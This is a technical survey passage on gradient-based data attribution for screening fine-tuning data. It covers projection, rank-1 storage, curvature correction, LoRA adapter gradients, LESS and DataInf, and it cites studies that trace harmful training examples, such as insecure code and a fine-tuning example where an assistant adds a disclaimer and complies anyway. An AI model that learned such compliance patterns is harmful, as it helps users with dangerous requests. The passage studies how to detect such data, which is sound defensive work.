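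This saving comes with larger errors when activations are similar. For example, if two single-token gradients have activations with a cosine similarity of 0.5 and unrelated output gradients, their true inner product is 0. A dense projection to 1,024 numbers has an error of 0.031. The two-sided projection multiplies an estimate of 0.5 by an estimate of 0, each made from only 32 numbers, and its error is about 0.095. However, errors from different layers partly cancel, and Llama-2-7B has seven linear layers in each of its 32 blocks, so storing 1,024 numbers per layer gives 229,376 numbers per example.

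GraSS, Hu and colleagues' method, discards most of the gradient's entries, keeping a random subset, and applies the sparse transform to the rest. FactGraSS, the version for linear layers, samples entries of the activation and the output gradient, multiplies the samples into a small gradient matrix and then applies the sparse transform. In the tests, this small matrix had twice as many entries per side as LoGra's final feature. FactGraSS compresses gradients faster than LoGra, though the passes through the model still take most of the time.

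Projection preserves sums and inner products but not operations on single weights. Adam, for example, divides each entry of a gradient by the square root of a running average of its squares. Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026) note that random projection does not preserve squares, so *Filter-then-Weight*, their method for picking and weighting examples during fine-tuning, keeps a separate running average of the projected gradients' squares. Each projected number mixes many weights, so this only approximates what Adam does. A developer who wants a score that accounts for the optimiser is better off applying Adam's rescaling before projecting.

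### Storing rank-1 factors

LoGra's 1,024 numbers per layer add up over a large dataset. LoRIF, Li and colleagues' method, compresses them further by treating each projected gradient as a matrix and keeping only its strongest component. For a projected gradient M, it finds two vectors u and v such that

M ≈ u vᵀ.

A few rounds of multiplying by M and its transpose are enough to find them. A 32 × 32 matrix then takes 32 + 32 = 64 numbers instead of 1,024. Reddy and colleagues use this setting in SimpleLoRIF, the simplified method they used to screen Tulu 3. They score only the last four blocks of the model. With seven linear layers per block and 2 bytes per number, the features of all 939,343 examples would take up about 3.4 GB, compared with 54 GB for the 32 × 32 matrices.

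To compare a candidate z with a reference h, a program does not rebuild the matrices. The inner product of two rank-1 matrices is a product of two ordinary inner products, so the similarity is

s(z, h) = Σ_ℓ (u_ℓ(z) · u_ℓ(h)) (v_ℓ(z) · v_ℓ(h)),

summed over the layers ℓ. This form is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two approximated gradients. A screen can therefore still average its references. It adds up the references' rank-1 matrices into one 32 × 32 matrix A_ℓ per layer, with a minus sign for the safe ones, and scores each candidate as Σ_ℓ u_ℓ(z) · A_ℓ v_ℓ(z).

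Rank-1 storage loses a lot of each gradient. Li and colleagues measured the share of a projected gradient's squared norm that its strongest component holds. In OLMo-3-7B, it was 39% for attention layers and 31% for the other linear layers. In the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, it was 74% and 55%. The share is this high because the gradient is a sum of one term per token, and the terms of different tokens are strongly correlated.

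Random projection's error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but rank-1 storage always keeps the dominant direction of a gradient and drops the rest. If the part of a gradient that pushes a model toward compliance is small next to the part that concerns the topic or the format, it could be missing from every stored feature, and averaging over more references would not recover it. Reddy and colleagues' rank-1 features did link insecure code to unrelated malicious answers, so they kept some of the relevant signal in that case.

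### Exact inner products without storing gradients

Gradient inner products can be computed exactly from activations and output gradients, so compression is not always necessary. For two examples with one token each, the gradients are b aᵀ and d cᵀ, where a and c are activations and b and d are output gradients, and their inner product is (b · d)(a · c). Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues call this the ghost dot-product. It requires no random matrix and never forms the full gradients.

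The computation needs much more memory when texts are longer. The inner product sums over every pair of tokens, one from each example, and the usual implementation builds a T × T table for every pair of examples, where T is the length in tokens. A batch of 32 candidates and 20 references, each 1,000 tokens long, gives 640 pairs and 640 million numbers, or 2.6 GB at 4 bytes each. Each layer needs 2.6 GB for activations and another 2.6 GB for output gradients.

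Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues reorder the calculation by summing the references' gradients into a single matrix before comparing each candidate with it. Memory then grows in proportion to text length instead of its square. They apply this to projected vectors, so their scores are approximate. In their tests on large batches of long texts, the ghost method ran out of memory, while the reordered version kept running until other parts of the model reached the memory limit.

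Applied to a safety screen with fixed references, the same reordering makes exact scoring practical. Let M_ℓ be the part of H − S that belongs to layer ℓ. Then

g(z) · (H − S) = Σ_ℓ Σₜ bₜ · (M_ℓ aₜ).

Multiplying each activation by M_ℓ takes the same arithmetic as the layer's forward pass, so an exact score takes about as much compute as four forward passes, three of which go to computing the gradient. This works on ordinary batches because activations and output gradients stay separate for each example. The program has to keep H − S in memory, and H − S is as large as the model. The cosine also requires the length of each candidate's gradient, which is computed by comparing the example's tokens with one another. This takes T × T numbers per example rather than per pair of examples.

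A developer with one fixed reference set thus has little reason to project gradients. Projection is useful when the references may change, or when someone wants to trace many behaviours to the same data.

### How much attribution quality survives

Most studies that measure the effect of compression use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares predictions with the results of retraining. Hu and colleagues retrained small models on 50 random halves of their data and tested several compression methods inside TRAK. The table gives the LDS by projection dimension.

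| Network | Compression | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 0.11 million weights | Dense Gaussian projection | 0.410 | 0.425 | 0.435 |
| | Random subset of entries | 0.380 | 0.405 | 0.432 |
| Image classifier, 4.8 million weights | Fast transform | 0.416 | 0.450 | 0.475 |
| | GraSS | 0.412 | 0.436 | 0.455 |
| Music model, 13.3 million weights | Fast transform | 0.291 | 0.359 | 0.401 |
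| | Random subset of entries | 0.128 | 0.146 | 0.147 |
| | GraSS | 0.284 | 0.324 | 0.341 |

Keeping a random subset of entries works almost as well as projection on the digit classifier but fails on the music model. Hu and colleagues do not have a theory of why it works when it does. The results probably differ because a random subset estimates an inner product well when many weights contribute evenly, but poorly when a few weights dominate, since the subset usually misses those few. A projection mixes all the weights into every number it keeps, so its estimate does not depend on which weights happen to be sampled.

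On GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the number of values kept per layer affected the LDS more than the compression method did. With 256, 1,024 and 4,096 values per layer, LoGra scored 0.119, 0.182 and 0.234, and FactGraSS scored 0.113, 0.178 and 0.236. A plain random subset scored 0.239 at the largest size.

In a larger test, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text and estimated the LDS from 100 random halves of the data, with five models for each. Every method in the table except the dot product corrects for curvature.

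| Method | Share of gradient kept by projection | Storage (GiB) | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactGraSS | 1/9,216 | 4.1 | 0.053 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/256 | 4.1 | 0.139 |
| FactGraSS | 1/2,304 | 16.6 | 0.097 |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 1/16 | 16.6 | 0.207 |
| LoGra | 1/1,024 | 36 | 0.137 |
| LoGra | 1/256 | 144 | 0.214 |
| Dot product, no curvature | 1/64 | 575 | 0.058 |
| LoGra | 1/64 | 575 | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 1/16 | 511 | 0.343 |
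| LoRIF without rank reduction | 1/16 | 2,298 | 0.388 |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed gradients | All | None stored | 0.394 |

Projecting each gradient to a sixteenth of its size barely lowers the LDS (0.388 against 0.394), but the features still take up more than 2 TB for a very small model. Cutting those features to rank 1 reduces storage to 16.6 GiB and the LDS to 0.207. For the same storage, a rank-1 factor of a large projection gives a higher LDS than the full matrix of a small one. LoRIF matches LoGra's LDS of 0.137 with about a ninth of the storage. Li and colleagues therefore advise making the projection as large as possible before raising the rank.

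Retraining on random subsets takes too much compute for larger models, so Li and colleagues use the tail-patch score for them. They train the model for one step on the examples that a method ranks highest for a query, then measure how much the probability of the query's answer rises. On OLMo-3-7B, LoGra scored 0.55% with 1,639 GiB of features. The rank-1 version of the same projection scored 0.50% with 81 GiB, and a rank-1 version of a projection 64 times larger scored 0.99% with 647 GiB. The tail-patch score suits safety screening better than the LDS because it depends only on the top of the ranking.

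Different compressions also disagree at the top of the ranking. Li and colleagues found that LoGra and LoRIF, the larger rank-1 version, ranked the same training example first for only 27% of 1,000 queries to OLMo-3-7B, and for 32% of queries to Apertus-70B. Some of the differing picks may have nearly equal influence, since thousands of examples in a large dataset resemble one another. When an AI judge rated how relevant the picks were to the query, it preferred LoRIF's about four times as often as LoGra's.

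Disagreement over single examples matters less when a developer removes many. Li and colleagues retrained GPT-2 without the quarter of the data that each method ranked highest for a given query. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 13.1 on that query with LoRIF's ranking and by 12.7 with LoGra's. When they removed only the top 128 blocks, the difference between the methods was not statistically significant. LoRIF's LDS in this setting was 0.343 and LoGra's was 0.312, so on the ten queries tested, a 10% higher LDS came with about a 3% larger rise in perplexity.

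Two other studies found weaker effects of projection dimension. Reddy and colleagues varied it while testing whether gradient features could predict which maths questions a model would newly get right after training, and it had little effect on ROC-AUC. Their final setting reached only 0.684 on that task, and errors that large from other sources make projection noise hard to detect. Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, after selecting its training data with projection dimensions of 32, 64, 128 and 256. The final accuracies were 29.7%, 28.4%, 28.7% and 30.2% respectively, with a spread between seeds of up to 1.6 points. Only the largest dimension stood out, and only slightly, although the paper describes a steady improvement with size.

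None of these scores measures how well a method ranks data against harmful references. Li and colleagues describe one relevant case, which they found by looking for examples that gradients surface and hidden states miss. In the fine-tuning data of OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF and LoGra independently ranked the same example first for many unrelated queries on sensitive subjects. In that example, the assistant notices a safety problem, adds a disclaimer and complies anyway. Hidden-state similarity instead returned examples that matched each query's topic but had much less effect on the model. The case shows that heavily compressed gradients can still find a harmful pattern of behaviour, but a hand-picked example doesn't show how often they miss such patterns.

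### Whether to correct for curvature

Most of these methods also apply the inverse of C, the curvature matrix from influence functions. C has p² entries for a model with p weights, but projection makes it manageable, because a program can estimate it from the stored features alone. If the rows of a matrix F are the features of all the training examples, the usual estimate is

C ≈ FᵀF + λI,

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The effect is easiest to see along the principal directions of F, the perpendicular directions in which the training gradients vary most to least. Let σᵢ measure how strongly the training gradients as a whole point along direction i, and let xᵢ and yᵢ be the components of the two gradients in that direction. The corrected score is

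Σᵢ xᵢ yᵢ / (σᵢ² + λ).

Directions that most training examples share, such as those for common phrasing or format, therefore count for little, and unusual directions count for more.

Sindlinger and colleagues correct each projected gradient once, multiplying it by C^(−1/2) and normalising the result. They then compare examples by plain cosine similarity, so later queries take no more compute than uncorrected ones. LoRIF keeps only the largest principal directions, because the full matrix grows with the square of the projection dimension. For one layer of GPT-2, with gradients projected to a sixteenth of their size, C would take up more than 80 GB. To compare influence functions with their simpler method, Pruthi and colleagues compressed the inverse itself with a random matrix, which takes d × p numbers instead of p², where d is the compressed size.

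Random projection is harder to justify, however, when the score involves an inverse. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers distances between gradients but not what happens after multiplying by an inverse. Hu and colleagues explain that C may map a vector in the projected space to one that lies partly outside it, and the projected curvature ignores that part. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives when projection preserves influence scores and how large the projection dimension must be. The analysis uses the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which curvature is large compared with λ. A projection dimension that is large enough for plain cosine similarity may therefore be too small for the corrected score.

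Reddy and colleagues drop the curvature correction. They argue that gradient similarity is enough because they use scores only to order examples for removal, which does not require calibrated estimates of influence. But the correction can change the order of the scores as well as their scale. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 1 for the first and 100 for the second, and the reference gradient is (0.6, 0.8). A candidate with gradient (1, 0) has an uncorrected score of 0.6, and one with gradient (0, 1) has 0.8. The correction leaves the first score at 0.6 but reduces the second to 0.008, which reverses the ranking.

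Li and colleagues found that such changes can matter. At equal storage, the plain dot product had an LDS of 0.058, while LoGra, which adds curvature, had an LDS of 0.312. Their plain score does not normalise the gradients, which may explain part of the gap. The difference was much smaller on OLMo-3-7B, where the tail-patch score was 0.41% without curvature and 0.55% with it. Sindlinger and colleagues normalised all their gradients and still found that the version without curvature was the weakest.

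Other evidence favours the simple score. Cosine similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC in Paulo and colleagues' test on bad career advice, and adding curvature did not make gradient scoring work in Li, Zhao and colleagues' test.

The length of training may explain the conflict. Suppose that the loss is quadratic with curvature c along some direction, and that an example pushes the weights by ηg in that direction at each of n training steps. The rest of the training pulls the weights back, so each push shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηc at every later step. The total movement is

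ηg (1 + (1 − ηc) + … + (1 − ηc)ⁿ⁻¹) = g (1 − (1 − ηc)ⁿ) / c.

When training is short, so that ηcn is small, the movement is about ηng. Every direction then has the same multiplier, so the plain inner product is correct. When training is long, the movement approaches g/c, which is the curvature correction. The results fit this pattern. Curvature helped with Li and colleagues' GPT-2 models and those of Sindlinger and colleagues, which were trained from scratch, but made little difference when Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,900 examples. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle the matter, but a safety screen usually precedes a short fine-tuning run, for which the plain score is the more natural choice.

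The two-sided score may also partly replace a curvature correction, because the directions that cancel between H and S are probably among those the correction would downweight.

Correcting for curvature adds little computation. Since C⁻¹ is symmetric, the corrected score equals g(z) · C⁻¹(H − S). A developer can estimate C from the features of a sample of the candidates, correct H − S once, and then score every candidate with an ordinary inner product. The developer can rank the candidates both with and without the correction, and a few fine-tuning runs on the examples where the rankings disagree would show which ranking predicts the damage better.

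## Using only the gradients of low-rank adapters

The methods in the last section shrink the gradient of a full weight matrix. A developer can instead compute gradients only for an adapter, a small add-on whose gradient is short to begin with. The standard kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 to make fine-tuning cheaper. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

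W + s B A.

A is an r × n matrix and B is an m × r matrix, where the rank r is small, often between 8 and 128. The scaling factor s is usually α/r, where α is a constant the developer picks. Training changes only A and B. At rank 128, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about one million weights, a sixteenth of the matrix's 16.8 million.

### The adapter gradient as a projection

Let G be the full gradient for W, a matrix of the same shape. If A and B change by small amounts dA and dB, the layer's combined weight changes by s(dB A + B dA), ignoring the product of the two small changes. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives the adapter's gradients from the fact that the loss then changes by the inner product of G with this weight change. Collecting the terms in dB and dA gives

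gradient for B = s G Aᵀ,

gradient for A = s Bᵀ G.

Both are pieces of the full gradient, and the adapter's own weights determine which pieces. For a candidate z and a harmful reference h, the inner product of the two adapter gradients is

s² [ (G(z) AᵀA) · G(h) + (BBᵀ G(z)) · G(h) ],

while full scoring uses G(z) · G(h). The adapter score is therefore close to the full one, up to a constant, when AᵀA or BBᵀ behaves like the identity matrix for the gradients in question.

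LoRA training normally starts with A random and B zero, so that the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. When B = 0, the gradient for A is also zero. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) notes that methods that use gradients to choose which adapter weights to update therefore give every entry of A an importance of zero. In a safety screen that uses these initial gradients, only the gradient for B contributes to the score, and the score depends on the random A through AᵀA.

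This is the random projection from the last section, applied to only one side of the gradient. For the single-token gradients b aᵀ and d cᵀ, the adapter score is proportional to (b · d)(Aa · Ac). The output gradients b and d are kept in full, and the activations a and c are each reduced to r numbers. Suppose the activations have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the output gradients 0.1. The true similarity is then 0.05, close to what He and colleagues measured between list-style answers and harmful examples. With a random A, the error in the estimate is about 0.01 at rank 128 and about 0.04 at rank 8. These errors partly cancel over many tokens and layers.

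Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that, for a fully connected layer, the inner products between examples' gradients under LoRA are probably close to those under full fine-tuning. Their proof assumes that training barely changes the gradients and that B stays near zero throughout.

A short warm-up run, meaning a little adapter training before scoring, breaks that assumption. After one step of plain gradient descent on warm-up data with gradient G_w, B is no longer zero but

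B = −η s G_w Aᵀ.

After warm-up, the columns of B are mixtures of the output gradients from the warm-up data. The BBᵀ term in the score compares candidate and reference gradients only along those directions, so the scores depend on the warm-up data. Warm-up also changes A and the gradients G, because it updates the model.

### What the adapter saves

In *LoFT* (2025), gradients and optimiser state for an m × n weight matrix with rank-r adapters grow with (m + n)r instead of mn. Xia and colleagues put rank-128 adapters on all the attention matrices of Llama-2-7B, for a total of 135 million trainable weights. At 2 bytes per entry, one gradient takes 270 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full model. A batch of 32 separate gradients takes 8.6 GB instead of 448 GB, so it fits on one processor. A dense projection to 8,192 numbers needs about 1.1 × 10¹² multiplications per example instead of 5.7 ×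 10¹³.

Using only adapter gradients can save more time by shortening the gradient vector than by speeding up the passes through the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, timed LESS, a method from Xia and colleagues, on two versions of Llama-2-7B. Scoring took 0.56 hours on the version tuned with LoRA and 140 hours on the one with all its weights tuned, although both runs stored 32 KB per example. Differences in the passes cannot explain a 250-fold gap, so most of it presumably comes from handling and projecting the much longer gradients.

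Computing only the adapter gradients reduces the arithmetic per example only modestly, from the equivalent of about three forward passes to a little over two. Backpropagating through a frozen layer takes about as much arithmetic as computing the gradient of its weights W, and an adapter removes only the second computation.

### How LESS scores data

Much of the design of safety screeners comes from LESS, though He and colleagues dropped its initial warm-up. In that warm-up, Xia and colleagues train an adapter on a random 5% of the candidate data for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each. They need it because the best checkpoints for scoring would come from training on the selected data, which isn't known until scoring is finished.

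At each checkpoint, they compute the adapter gradient g of every candidate and convert it into the step that the Adam optimiser would take. Adam keeps a running average m of past gradients and another, v, of their squares, both left over from the warm-up. With decay rates β₁ and β₂ and a small constant ε, the candidate's update at step t is

u(z) = m′ / √(v′ + ε), where

m′ = (β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g) / (1 − β₁ᵗ),

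v′ = (β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²) / (1 − β₂ᵗ).

All operations act entry by entry. The average m is the same for every candidate, so only g differs between candidates. A random projection then reduces each update to 8,192 numbers.

The references are a few solved examples of the target skill: 285 for MMLU, the general-knowledge test, 69 for a reasoning benchmark called BBH and only 9 for TyDiQA, which tests question answering in several languages. Their gradients stay raw, without the Adam conversion, and go through the same projection. Xia and colleagues average them within each subtask, such as one school subject or one language. With R for that average and η for the mean learning rate of an epoch, a candidate's score for a subtask is

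Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(Rᵢ, uᵢ(z)),

summed over the four checkpoints i. The final score is the highest over all subtasks, and the top 5% of candidates become the training set. A safety screen would replace the subtasks with categories of harm and discard the top of the list.

Taking the highest score across subtasks can skew the selection when the scores differ in scale. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, used LESS on Llama-3-8B with seven benchmarks at once. Influence on some benchmarks was much larger in scale than on others, so the selection heavily favoured MMLU, without a matching gain in MMLU accuracy. Averaged over the benchmarks, LESS beat random selection with 5% of the data (43.9 against 43.4) but lost to it with 10% (44.4 against 44.9) and 15% (45.2 against 45.7). To correct this,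 they first standardise the scores for each reference before comparing them. A screen with several categories of harm probably needs the same step, or one category could dominate the selection.

### How much warm-up the scores need

Xia and colleagues varied the amount of warm-up data and also tried scoring with two models that had no warm-up, the original Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The table gives the results after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the selected 5%.

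| Scoring model | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, no warm-up | 46.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, no warm-up | 47.9 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 46.2 |
| Warm-up on 5% of the data | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 49.3 |
| Warm-up on 25% | 51.3 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 49.9 |
| Warm-up on 100% | 51.6 | 57.9 | 41.9 | 50.5 |

Without warm-up, the selected data was hardly better than a random selection. Warming up on 5% of the data gave most of the gain, and warming up on twenty times as much added 1.2 points. Xia and colleagues conclude that gradient features change a lot at the start of fine-tuning and little after that.

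The comparison is imperfect because the models without warm-up had no Adam averages, so Xia and colleagues scored them with plain gradients. A separate test suggests that this matters little. With warm-up on all the data, plain gradients averaged 49.7 and Adam updates 50.5, so the optimiser accounts for about 0.8 of the 4.3 points between no warm-up and full warm-up. The rest could come from the non-zero B, from the model's adjustment to the data, or from scoring at four checkpoints instead of one.

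These results may not apply to safety screening. He and colleagues' two-sided score separated harmful from safe Alpaca examples using a chat model with no warm-up. One plausible reason is that refusal, the behaviour at risk, is already present in a chat model's starting weights, whereas a new skill develops during training.

A warm-up also poses a risk that skill selection does not have, because the sample comes from the data under suspicion and may weaken the scoring model's refusals before it scores anything. This resembles the real training run, in which Wang and colleagues found that most of the drift toward unsafe weights happens early. But a model that already complies has a low loss on the harmful references, which makes their gradients less informative about how compliance begins. Warming up on trusted data avoids this, but the resulting features fit the candidates less well. Which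 choice screens better appears to be untested.

Adapter features have predicted task accuracy less consistently on newer models and data. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) sorted a pool of candidate examples into ten groups by how similar their LESS features were to those of a target task, then trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group. Loss on the reference examples rose steadily from the closest group to the farthest, as the theory predicts, and accuracy followed the same order on four of five tasks. With newer models and a different pool, loss still followed the ranking, but accuracy did so less consistently. Safety screening also relies on a link between loss on reference examples and the model's behaviour.

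### DataInf and curvature for adapters

An adapter has few enough weights to make the curvature correction from influence functions look affordable. Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, estimate the curvature matrix C layer by layer from the adapter gradients gᵢ of n training examples, and avoid inverting it by swapping the order of averaging and inversion:

( (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI )⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σ ( gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI )⁻¹.

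Each matrix on the right has a simple exact inverse, because it is a multiple of the identity plus one outer product. The corrected score for a layer then needs only inner products:

(1/λ) [ g(h) · g(z) − (1/n) Σᵢ (g(h) · gᵢ)(gᵢ · g(z)) / (λ + |gᵢ|²) ].

This is the plain score minus a penalty for directions that both gradients share with the training data. On one dataset, computing 4,500 scores took 13 seconds, while exact inversion took more than three hours.

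The swap in DataInf is a rough approximation. Suppose every training gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with one common direction and the layer's adapter has 10,000 weights. With the λ that Kwon and colleagues use, exact inversion shrinks the component along that direction about 25,000-fold, while DataInf shrinks it by a quarter. Kwon and colleagues show that the bound on the error grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer, so they argue for using the method on adapters. They tested it on RoBERTa-large, a small language model, with adapters of rank 1, 2 and 4. At rank 1 on one task, DataInf had a correlation of 0.64 with exact influence and the plain inner product had 0.50. The correlation generally fell as the rank rose. Exact influence was computed only over the adapter's weights, so the test does not show how well either score tracks influence in the full model. At a higher rank,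 the adapter captures more of the full gradient, but DataInf approximates the adapter's curvature less well.

Kwon and colleagues tested DataInf on a demonstration task. They trained Llama-2-13B-Chat on ten types of arithmetic problem and checked whether the highest-scoring training examples were of the same type as the test problem. With DataInf, 99.9% were, compared with 25.8% with the plain inner product. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test on Llama-2-7B and found that the two methods did about equally well (85.2% and 85.1%).

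In that study, DataInf found harmful data reliably only when half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. In that case, its top-ranked example for a harmful answer was itself harmful 92.5% of the time on Llama-2-7B. The rate fell to 52.5% when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and to 7.3% when 8% were. On a Mistral model, the corresponding rates were 92.5%, 7.5% and 10.0%. DataInf's accuracy also fluctuated during adapter training, closely tracking that of the plain inner product, which suggests that its correction changed little.

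### When adapter rankings should match full rankings

The right standard for an adapter score depends on how the developer will train. By the formula in *LoRA-GA²* (2026), which holds for small steps from B = 0, LoRA training moves the layer's weight by roughly

−η s² Σₜ Gₜ AᵀA,

where the sum runs over training steps. If the developer will train the same adapter that did the scoring, its gradient covers exactly the weights that will move, and the full gradient includes directions that training cannot reach. Adapter scoring is then the more faithful method as well as the cheaper one. Xia and colleagues tested LESS in nearly this setting, since they used LoRA for both the warm-up and the final training.

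If the developer will tune all the weights, the adapter score leaves out everything that AᵀA removes. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) gives a bound on the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning that contains the factor ‖I − AᵀA‖, and shows that this factor is smallest when the rows of A are perpendicular and have unit length. Whenever the rank is below n, A maps some activation directions to zero, so the minimum is 1, and a better initialization can spread the loss of information evenly but cannot remove it.

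Where the adapters are placed matters as well as their rank. Attention matrices hold only about a third of the weights in Llama-2-7B's blocks, so attention-only adapters, such as those LESS uses, provide no gradients for the other two thirds.

Activations with one unusually large entry cause another mismatch. According to *GraLoRA* (2025), such an outlier affects a single column of the full gradient but dominates the entire adapter gradient, because A mixes the columns. The outlier strongly affects a plain inner product of either type of gradient. Adam rescales each entry separately, so it can shrink the outlier's column in the full gradient, but it cannot separate the outlier from the rest of the adapter gradient.

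Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapter training also diverge over time. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a RoBERTa model to judge whether one sentence implies another, and compares the gradients of clear examples with those of examples on which human annotators disagreed. Under full fine-tuning, the cosine similarity between the two gradients fell from about 0.95 to between 0.20 and 0.40 within 800 steps, while with a rank-4 adapter it stayed between about 0.67 and 0.97. If harmful-acting and harmless examples behave like these two groups, their adapter gradients could look alike even when full gradients would tell them apart. The result comes from one seed on a small model, and each curve follows a different training run, so it does not isolate the adapter's effect on scoring. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey,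 reports a related difference after instruction tuning, with LoRA models staying closer to their prior knowledge and fully tuned models fitting the new data more closely.

### Adapter scores on harmful data

*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, from the group behind the 2024 study, mixed 250 openly harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary Alpaca ones and fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA. For each harmful answer a model then gave, the paper ranked the training data and counted the harmful examples in the top 100. A random ranking would put 5 there on average.

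| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInf | 0.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Inner product of normalised gradients | 28.1% | 42.5% | 41.5% |
| LESS | 42.5% | 55.6% | 45.3% |
| Hidden states and their gradients | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100% |

The last row is the paper's method, which uses one layer's activations and not the weights. LESS does far better than chance, but on every model more than 40% of its top picks are harmless. As in the 2024 study, openly harmful examples are the easy case for activation-based methods.

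They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. Harmful examples made up 85.1% of LESS's top 100 when the model had a trained adapter, and 28.3% when all the weights had been tuned and LESS used gradients for all of them. Their own method found almost all the harmful examples in both models, so the harmful data was still detectable after full tuning. Projection noise does not grow with the number of weights, so compression alone should not have caused the drop. These results suggest that adapter gradients were the better signal, but the two figures come from differently trained models. LESS's score on the adapter-tuned model also varied between experiments, from 42.5% in the main experiment to 85.1% in this one. That difference is 42.6 points, compared with 56.8 points between adapter and full gradients.

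No study appears to have scored the same examples on the same model with both adapter gradients and full gradients and compared the safety rankings. The experiment would need little compute because, for an adapter with B = 0, both scores come from the same activations and output gradients. Full scoring multiplies each activation by the layer's part of H − S, and adapter scoring multiplies the activation by AᵀA first. Apart from the gradient lengths needed for normalisation, one run over a few thousand examples would give the full ranking and the adapter ranking at several adapter ranks. The top-k overlap at the filter's cut-off would show how many of the full ranking's top examples each adapter rank misses.

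## Scoring only some layers, tokens and checkpoints

Using only adapter gradients gives a shorter gradient vector but still requires most of the backward pass. To shorten the passes or run fewer of them, a developer has to omit the lower layers, the later tokens of each response, the later stages of training or some of the examples from the score.

### Stopping the backward pass early

Computing the gradient of a block's weights requires the block's activations, which the forward pass has already computed, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output, which comes from the blocks above. A program that scores only the top four blocks can therefore stop the backward pass after the fourth block from the top. It still has to run the full forward pass, because the loss depends on the last block's output, which depends on every block below.

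Count the forward pass as one unit of compute and the full backward pass as two. Scoring the top k of L blocks then takes

1 + 2k/L

units per example. For the top four of 32 blocks that is 1.25 units instead of 3, a saving of 58%. No choice of k brings the total below one unit, so the largest possible gain is threefold. Memory falls as well, since the program keeps activations only for the blocks it scores, and the freed memory allows larger batches.

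Reddy and colleagues built SimpleLoRIF around this saving, so it scores only the top four blocks. They chose four after an ablation that varied, one at a time, the number of blocks, the projection dimension, the number of tokens read per example and the size of the scoring model.

The ablation used maths questions and no safety data. Reddy and colleagues computed a compressed gradient for every training and test question, using the loss on the answer only, and scored each test question by its cosine similarity to the nearest training question. The ROC-AUC measured how well this score identified the test questions that the model answered correctly only after training. Scoring two blocks gave 0.65 and scoring four gave 0.684, while six or eight added little. The projection dimension barely affected accuracy or speed, and smaller scoring models lost too much accuracy.

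The reported 91.53% speedup over the version without the block limit could mean two things. If running time fell by 91.53%, the four-block version was about twelve times as fast. The shorter backward pass explains at most a factor of three, so the rest would have to come from larger batches and from projecting and factorising fewer layers. If the program instead handled 91.53% more examples per hour, it was 1.9 times as fast, which the shorter pass alone could explain.

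An AUC of 0.684 is modest, and the maths task resembles safety screening only loosely. A maths question that helps a model with another maths question probably shares its vocabulary and method, whereas a safety screen has to link texts as different as a kitchen list and a burglary. The best evidence that four blocks can capture such a link is the insecure-code test, which reached 0.865 on a Mistral model with the same four-block features. SafeTulu, the dataset that Reddy and colleagues filtered using four-block scores, also produced safer models than the unfiltered data.

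None of these tests measures how closely a four-block ranking follows the ranking from all blocks. A simple model gives an idea of what to expect. The full score is a sum of one contribution per block. Suppose that all L contributions vary equally across examples and that any two blocks' contributions have a correlation of c. The score from k blocks then has a correlation with the full score of

√( k(1 + (L − 1)c) / (L(1 + (k − 1)c)) ).

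The table gives the values for a model with 32 blocks.

| Blocks scored | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Four blocks are enough for a coarse filter if the blocks' scores mostly agree on which examples are risky, but if the scores are largely unrelated, a four-block ranking will barely resemble the full one. In real models, blocks also differ in gradient size, so a few could dominate the sum. A developer can measure the agreement by running the full backward pass on a few thousand examples and comparing the scores block by block.

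### Whether the top blocks are the right ones

Reddy and colleagues chose the top blocks because they take the least compute, and the structure of the loss gives a reason to be careful there. At each position the model outputs a list p of probabilities for the next token. The gradient of the loss with respect to the raw output scores is p − y, where y has a 1 for the actual next token and 0 everywhere else. For two positions in two different texts, with actual next tokens w and w′, the inner product is

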